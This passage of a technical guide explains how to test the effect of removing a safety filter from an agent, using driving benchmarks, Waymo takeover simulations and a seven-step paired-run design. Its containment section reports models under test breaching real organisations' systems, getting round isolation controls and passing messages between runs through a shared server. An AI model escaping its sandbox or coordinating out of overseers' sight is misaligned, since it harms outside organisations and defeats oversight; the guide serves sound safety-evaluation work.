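|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (simple rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules and short simulations) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with learned corrections) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

In one example, IDM scored badly in the open-loop test because it chose a different lane from the human driver, but it scored well in the closed-loop test because it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

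In the last two rows, PDM-Hybrid has twice the open-loop score of PDM-Closed but drives no better, because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path. PDM-Hybrid changes only the part after that.

The simulated traffic might have favoured IDM, because the cars that react also use IDM, but this can't explain much of its lead in the table. IDM did just as well when the other cars followed their recorded paths. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns of the same possible bias in its own similar results.

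Newer open-loop tests try to predict what would happen if the car followed a planned path. One of them, NAVSIM, simulates the path for four seconds while other road users follow their recorded paths, and scores collisions, progress and comfort. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared eight systems' published NAVSIM scores with their closed-loop scores on another benchmark and found a rank correlation of 0.90. They report −0.36 across seven systems for the older measure, distance from the recorded path, where a perfect predictor would give −1. However, the seven pairs of results in the paper give about −0.14, which makes the older measure look even less useful.

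Even with a correlation of 0.90, individual predictions can be wrong. The system with the best collision score in NAVSIM ranked third overall there but fifth in closed-loop driving, where it probably lost points for driving too slowly. Such errors matter for a removal test because it compares only two versions of one agent. Removing a filter may also make the agent less cautious, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that the two tests score caution differently.

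*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025), a larger study with less encouraging results, tested 82 variants of a driving model on longer and more complex simulated routes. No existing open-loop measure, including NAVSIM's score, had a correlation above about 0.61 with driving quality. The researchers raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and checking how much its output changed. When they measured it by comparing several separately trained models instead, the correlation rose to 0.80.

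A similar measure might help identify which interventions in a filter's log deserve attention, but it would still cover only logged states. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, recommends treating open-loop scores as supporting evidence because they can't measure accumulated errors or the ability to recover.

### Simulating what would have followed a takeover

A safety driver in a self-driving car works much like a filter, and each takeover is an intervention. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with safety drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) estimates what would have happened if these drivers had never taken over.

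For each takeover, they simulated a few seconds of driving, starting from the car's position and speed just before the takeover. They gave the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was using at the time. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded position, they replaced that person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve.

This replacement matters because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the software slows down for a pedestrian, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. The car behind has no reason to brake in the recording, so in the simulation it would drive into the slower car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

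The cars with safety drivers had 19 actual contacts, ranging from a pedestrian walking into a stationary car to collisions that set off airbags. The simulations added 27 contacts that the takeovers had prevented. Removing the safety drivers would therefore have raised the total from 19 to 46, or from about 3.1 to 7.5 per million miles. Schwall and colleagues expected none of these contacts to cause severe injuries, but noted that 6.1 million miles are too few to estimate how often severe collisions happen.

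More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so there must have been at least 27,000 takeovers. Most were for reasons unrelated to safety, but from the count alone, we couldn't rule out a collision after every one. The simulations reduced the upper limit on collisions from at least 27,000 to 27, but that figure depends on the simulations being right about nearly all the other takeovers. If they missed a contact in one takeover out of a thousand, the true effect of removing the safety drivers would be about twice as large.

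The simulations can be wrong in either direction because the models produce one fixed response to each situation, while a real driver might have been distracted at the critical moment or reacted unusually quickly. The simulations also leave out any second collision that might follow the first.

Waymo's cars also drove 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel and had one contact. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, we would expect about 0.5. The result is consistent with the simulations, but the distance is far too short to confirm them. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company considers neither simulation nor driving sufficient on its own for deciding whether its cars are ready.

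Simulating a few seconds works well for this kind of harm, because a collision that a takeover prevents would usually have happened almost immediately. It would be much less useful for the delivery robot. If we followed the robot for only five steps after it took the shortcut, we would count a cost of 5 in the building with no exit and about 1.9 in the other building. The second figure is nearly right, since the full cost there is about 2. But in the building with no exit, the full cost of a shortcut at the start of the delivery is 99.

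## How should a removal test be designed to catch the effect?

To catch the whole effect, a removal test must let the unconstrained agent run where its mistakes do no real harm, and compare it with the constrained agent from the same starting points. The seven steps below build such a test. We can try each step on the shortcut example, both in the building where the region beyond the shortcut has no exit and in the building where the robot leaves that region with probability 0.5 per step.

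### Step 1: Decide what to remove and hold the rest constant

The experimenter first chooses whether to switch off a filter, retrain the agent without it, or tell the agent it is gone. If the filter is switched off, both conditions need the same weights, prompts, tool descriptions and sampling settings.

A filter may do more than block actions, such as delay each one. A simple way to remove only the blocking is to leave the filter running in both arms and ignore its verdicts in the unconstrained arm. The delay then stays the same, and the filter records what it would have blocked.

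Before the first run, the experimenter should also write down what counts as harm, how long an episode lasts, and how large an effect would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a limit chosen beforehand. Without such a limit, readers can easily mistake a null result from a small test for evidence that removal is safe.

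### Step 2: Run both agents to the end from the same starts

The test runs each arm once to completion from every starting point, in a simulator or a sealed copy of the real environment. It is easy to give the arms unequal starts by mistake. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe training methods, they found comparisons in which only the safe agents had easier starting conditions, along with other inconsistencies. After they corrected for these problems, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

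The two runs should also share their chance events, as in the first-disagreement argument. This makes the costs of the two runs rise and fall together, which reduces the noise in their difference:

variance of the average difference = [Var(u) + Var(c) − 2 × Cov(u, c)] / number of pairs

Here Var(u) and Var(c) are the variances of the two agents' costs per run, and Cov(u, c) is their covariance.

Giving both runs the same random seed doesn't ensure that matching events get the same random numbers. A random number generator usually produces its numbers in a fixed order, so if the filter uses one extra number at step 40, every later event in that run gets a different number from its counterpart in the other run. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe this problem in simulations of epidemics and solve it by calculating each random number from the seed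 and a label for the event, such as "person at the east door, step 60". *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that without such matching, paired runs quickly stop varying together after their first difference.

Buffalo and colleagues also suggest checking the pairing with a placebo vaccine that uses random numbers but protects nobody. The equivalent here is a dummy filter that draws random numbers and passes every action. If adding the filter changes the outcome of a run, the pairing is broken, but matching outcomes don't prove that the pairing works. Broken pairing doesn't bias either agent's average, but it loses the variance reduction and makes claims about single runs unreliable.

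Language models choose their words partly at random, and an experimenter can share those random draws between runs too. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did this for different models answering the same questions. They needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions than with independent draws. Sharing the draws doesn't change the probability of each model's answers. The benefit is probably smaller for agents, because the two conversations contain different text after a refusal.

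Another way to make the runs match is to have the agent always choose its most likely next word, as Sankar and colleagues did in one of their two benchmarks, but this also changes the agent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against reducing randomness just to reduce noise, and gives an example where this raises a model's expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

For the shortcut, complete runs give the right answers, 36.6 and 1.9, but they vary a great deal. In the building with no exit, the cost per run has a standard deviation of about 36, so the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 3.6. Pairing can't reduce this error because the constrained robot's cost is always 0.

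### Step 3: Branch at the first intervention

If the environment can save and restore its state, the experimenter doesn't need two complete runs from every start:

1. Run the constrained agent, and save everything at the first intervention, before the filter replaces the action or sends a refusal.
2. Continue one copy with the filter and the other without it, both to the end of the episode.
3. Record the difference in cost between the two copies. If the filter never intervened, record zero.
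4. Average these differences over all episodes.

The average over all episodes estimates J(u) − J(c), because the two runs are identical up to the first intervention. For the shortcut with no exit, about 63 episodes in 100 have a branch. In those episodes, the unfiltered copy's cost is about 58 higher on average, so the average over all episodes is again 36.6. In the other building, the extra cost is about 3 per branch, and the average over all episodes is 1.9.

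Branching at every intervention and adding up the differences would bring back the overestimate of 49.5. A mask has no interventions to mark the branch point, so the experimenter can use one random draw at each step to choose both a masked and an unmasked action, and branch when the two first differ.

The saved copy has to include the agent's state as well as its environment. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring an agent's environment, doesn't rewind the agent's context, so information about failed attempts remains there after a rollback. This is useful in ordinary work, but in a removal test it would carry information from one branch into the other. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) saves the conversation, the agent's state, the tools' state, the simulated user's context and the random seed.

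We can test whether restoring a saved state works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, call an environment forkable if a fixed sequence of actions produces the same distribution of results from the restored copy as from the original state. They ran each candidate programming task three more times and kept only the tasks that behaved consistently. *StateGuard* (2026) replays a recorded run up to a branch point and treats the branch as invalid if there is any mismatch before that point. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a physics simulator, requiring the same actions and seed to reproduce the run bit for bit.

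Further copies can test milder constraints. The template in *BLINDSPOT* (2026) branches a recorded run at a safety-critical decision and tries alternatives such as asking for approval or narrowing the action's scope. Such tests could show that a filter is stricter than necessary, even though removing it would be dangerous.

### Step 4: Score both policies on both sets of states

The first three steps measure the effect but don't explain it. To separate changed actions from changed states, the experimenter takes saved states from each agent's runs, lets each policy act for one step in a copy of each state, and records the immediate cost. This gives four totals per episode. The table shows them for the shortcut with no exit and for the earlier robot example, in which the filter stops the robot at a door for 60 steps and going through the door causes one scratch.

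| Example | States taken from | Cost of constrained agent's actions | Cost of unconstrained agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Constrained runs | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | Unconstrained runs | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Door | Constrained runs | 0 | 60 |
| Door | Unconstrained runs | 0 | 1 |

In each example, the true effect is the bottom right figure minus the top left. Moving across a row changes only the actions, and moving down a column changes only the states. For the shortcut, the actions make no difference in either row, so the whole effect comes from the states.

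At the door, the split between actions and states depends on which is changed first. Changing the actions first gives the earlier split of 60 for the actions and −59 for the states, while changing the states first gives 1 for the actions and 0 for the states. No single figure for "the part due to actions" is correct, so a report should give all four totals.

Disagreement rates can't replace the costs, because they can be low even when removing the constraint is harmful. For the shortcut with no exit, the agents disagree in 1 per cent of the constrained agent's states and about 0.6 per cent of the unconstrained agent's, because they act identically inside the region.

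### Step 5: Measure the visitation shift

One measure is the share of states reached by the unconstrained agent that resemble none reached by the constrained agent. This share is 36.6 per cent when the shortcut has no exit and 1.9 per cent when it has one. In a small grid, "resemble" can mean that the states are identical. In a continuous environment, positions and speeds hardly ever repeat exactly, so the measure needs a distance threshold, and the result depends on the threshold chosen.

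Even with the constraint in place, new runs will reach some states that earlier runs did not. A removal test can measure this baseline with a second set of constrained runs, much as the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument* compares two samples from the same model. If 8 per cent of the states in the second set are new, and 10 per cent are new in an equally large set of unconstrained runs, removing the filter accounts for only about 2 percentage points. The share of new states also misses changes in how often the agents visit states they share.

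A classifier can detect those changes. The experimenter trains it on equal numbers of states from each agent and tests how often it can tell which agent a state came from. The best possible rule picks the agent that visits the state more often, and its accuracy is

best accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

For the shortcut, the best rule scores 68 per cent with no exit and 51 per cent with one, where guessing would score 50. A real classifier may do worse than the best rule, so a low score doesn't rule out a shift. A high score may reflect something trivial, such as a timestamp or the wording of a refusal. States from one run also resemble each other, so a classifier may score well only because it recognises the run. It therefore needs testing on complete runs left out of its training data.

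Neither measure shows whether the new states are harmful. It helps to look at the states that the classifier most confidently assigns to the unconstrained agent, and at any harm they cause.

### Step 6: Vary the horizon

A short test can badly underestimate the effect on a longer task. The table shows how the shortcut's effect grows with episode length. The last column counts one harm per run, however long the robot stays in the region with no exit.

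| Steps, T | No exit | Exit with probability 0.5 per step | No exit, harm counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 113 | 3.9 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 302 | 7.8 | 0.98 |

When robots can leave the region, doubling the horizon roughly doubles the effect. When they can't, doubling it from 25 to 50 steps nearly quadruples the effect. At longer horizons, the increase per doubling falls back towards a factor of two, because most robots are already in the region and the harm counted in an episode can't exceed its number of steps. If we count harm only once per episode, the effect levels off near 1.

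The longest test should last at least as long as the task in real use. If we had tested only 25 steps in the building with no exit and multiplied by four, we would have predicted 11 for a full delivery instead of 36.6. If the agent doesn't react to how much time is left, one set of long runs is enough, because the experimenter can add up the costs at several points in each run.

### Step 7: Restore the constraint midway

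Someone who removes a constraint may plan to switch it back on if anything goes wrong. To test this plan, we let the agent run without the constraint for part of the episode and then restore it.

If the filter is off for the first 50 steps of a delivery and on for the other 50, nearly 40 per cent of the robots in the building with no exit are in the region by step 50 and stay there. Restoring the filter stops others from entering, which reduces the cost of the second half from 26.1 to 19.7. In the other building, it reduces that cost from 0.98 to 0.04.

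The result of a removal test depends on whether the agent has reached a state from which no action can save it. Wang and colleagues' SafeMCP paper classifies a state as unsafe if every available action leads to catastrophic failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Hamilton and colleagues tested filters that keep the agent in recoverable states. Such a filter may be of little use once the agent is outside those states.

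Restoring the filter after different delays shows how long an operator has to react. In the building with no exit, restoring it even one step after the agent takes the shortcut is too late.

### How many episodes does the test need?

Suppose harm occurs in 1 per cent of episodes with the filter and 3 per cent without it. We want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The usual approximation, which *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also uses, gives

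episodes per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With 100 episodes per arm, we would expect one harmful episode in one arm and three in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling 1 per cent from 2 per cent takes about 2,300 episodes per arm.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If every episode that ends in harm with the filter also does so without it, about 385 pairs are enough to distinguish a 1 per cent harm rate from a 3 per cent rate. If the filter intervenes in a fifth of the episodes, only 77 of those pairs need a second continuation. The test then takes 385 complete runs and 77 partial ones, instead of 1,530 complete runs.

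Steps within an episode aren't independent samples. If a robot enters the region with no exit at step 10, that single decision produces 90 harmful steps. Treating all 10,000 steps from 100 unconstrained runs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 for the average cost, about a seventh of the correct value. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

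Branches from the same episode also belong in the same group, as do repeated runs from the same start. A claim about a training method, rather than one trained agent, also requires testing several agents, because results can vary between random seeds.

### Are full runs too expensive?

Branching takes less computation than separate full runs, but the saving can be modest. Nakash and colleagues tested customer-service agents on airline tasks. Two full conversations and two branches per task used 658,000 tokens (pieces of text) in total, 8 per cent fewer than the 715,000 used by four full conversations. Both set-ups found failures in 40 tasks. Li and colleagues branched up to four times per run while training a programming agent, which raised the computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours for the same number of original runs. A removal test needs at most one extra continuation per episode.

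Nakash and colleagues choose branch points and customer replies that are likely to change what the agent does. This helps them find failures, but the failure rate in those branches isn't the rate in ordinary use. Branching at the first intervention avoids this problem, as long as the average still includes episodes without an intervention.

An experimenter can also run the test in stages. A few dozen branches may be enough to reveal a large effect, and the full number of episodes is necessary only if the decision is still unclear after the early results.

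### What if the simulator is wrong?

A simulator is most likely to be wrong in states that nobody has visited, which are the ones the filter kept the agent out of. For the shortcut, the effect depends almost entirely on the probability of leaving the region. With probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 per step, the effect is 36.6, 28.3, 8.3 and 1.9 respectively. Running the test under several assumptions shows what to check, though not which assumption is right. Someone could place a real robot in the region under supervision and see whether it gets out.

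For agents that use software, a sealed copy of the real programs is usually better than a language model that imitates them. It is harder to find a substitute for simulated people. Nakash and colleagues note that simulated customers tend to be too cooperative, so they rarely give the unusual replies that expose some failures. If the filter mainly protects against difficult customers, a test with agreeable ones will understate the filter's effect.

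### Containing the unconstrained arm

The most serious objection to a removal test is that the unconstrained arm is dangerous. In 2026, models being tested without their usual safeguards broke into real organisations' systems. Three incidents happened because a misconfiguration left internet access open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In another, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

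Anthropic lists precautions that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the test, monitoring the logs while it runs, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Its prompts told the models that they had no internet access, so a model could mistake a real system for part of the exercise. The incidents occurred in only 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so a pilot of a few hundred runs would probably have looked safe.

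Services that several runs share need as much attention as the sandbox. OpenAI's models reached the internet through a server that supplied software packages, and separate runs also used it to exchange messages. In a removal test, such messages would break containment and also invalidate the statistics, because the runs would no longer be independent.

We think a removal test should have an outer barrier that stays in place in both arms of the test. It can block all outside connections, replace real accounts with dummies, and stop a run at a preset level of damage. The barrier is another filter, so the test measures what the inner filter adds while the barrier is working.

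If the barrier stops a run before any harm occurs, it is unknown whether the run would have caused harm. If this happens in 12 of 400 unconstrained runs, the report should give two harm rates, one counting those 12 as harmful and one counting them as harmless. The two rates will differ by 3 percentage points. The 12 runs should not be left out, because they are among the most likely to have ended badly.

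If nobody can contain the agent well enough, it shouldn't run without the filter. The experimenter then has to rely on the limits from the constrained agent's logs, even if those limits are wide.

### When is a same-state comparison enough?

If an agent's actions can't affect later states, as with a model that answers unrelated single prompts, comparing immediate costs captures the whole effect, so the test doesn't need to run the unconstrained agent.

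The first-disagreement limit may also be enough to answer the question. For example, if harm counts at most once per delivery and the filter intervened in 3 of 10,000 deliveries, removing it would probably add less than 1 harmful delivery per 1,000, even allowing for sampling error.

A same-state comparison can also work when the experimenter already knows what follows each blocked action. For example, a filter might only stop the robot from sounding its horn in a quiet corridor, where the noise ends within a step and affects nothing else. Multiplying the number of blocked actions by the harm of each would then give an accurate estimate of the total harm.

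Developers can compare two versions of a filter on a fixed set of states and reject the one that misses obvious dangers. They still need to test the version that passes in live runs to measure how much harm it prevents.
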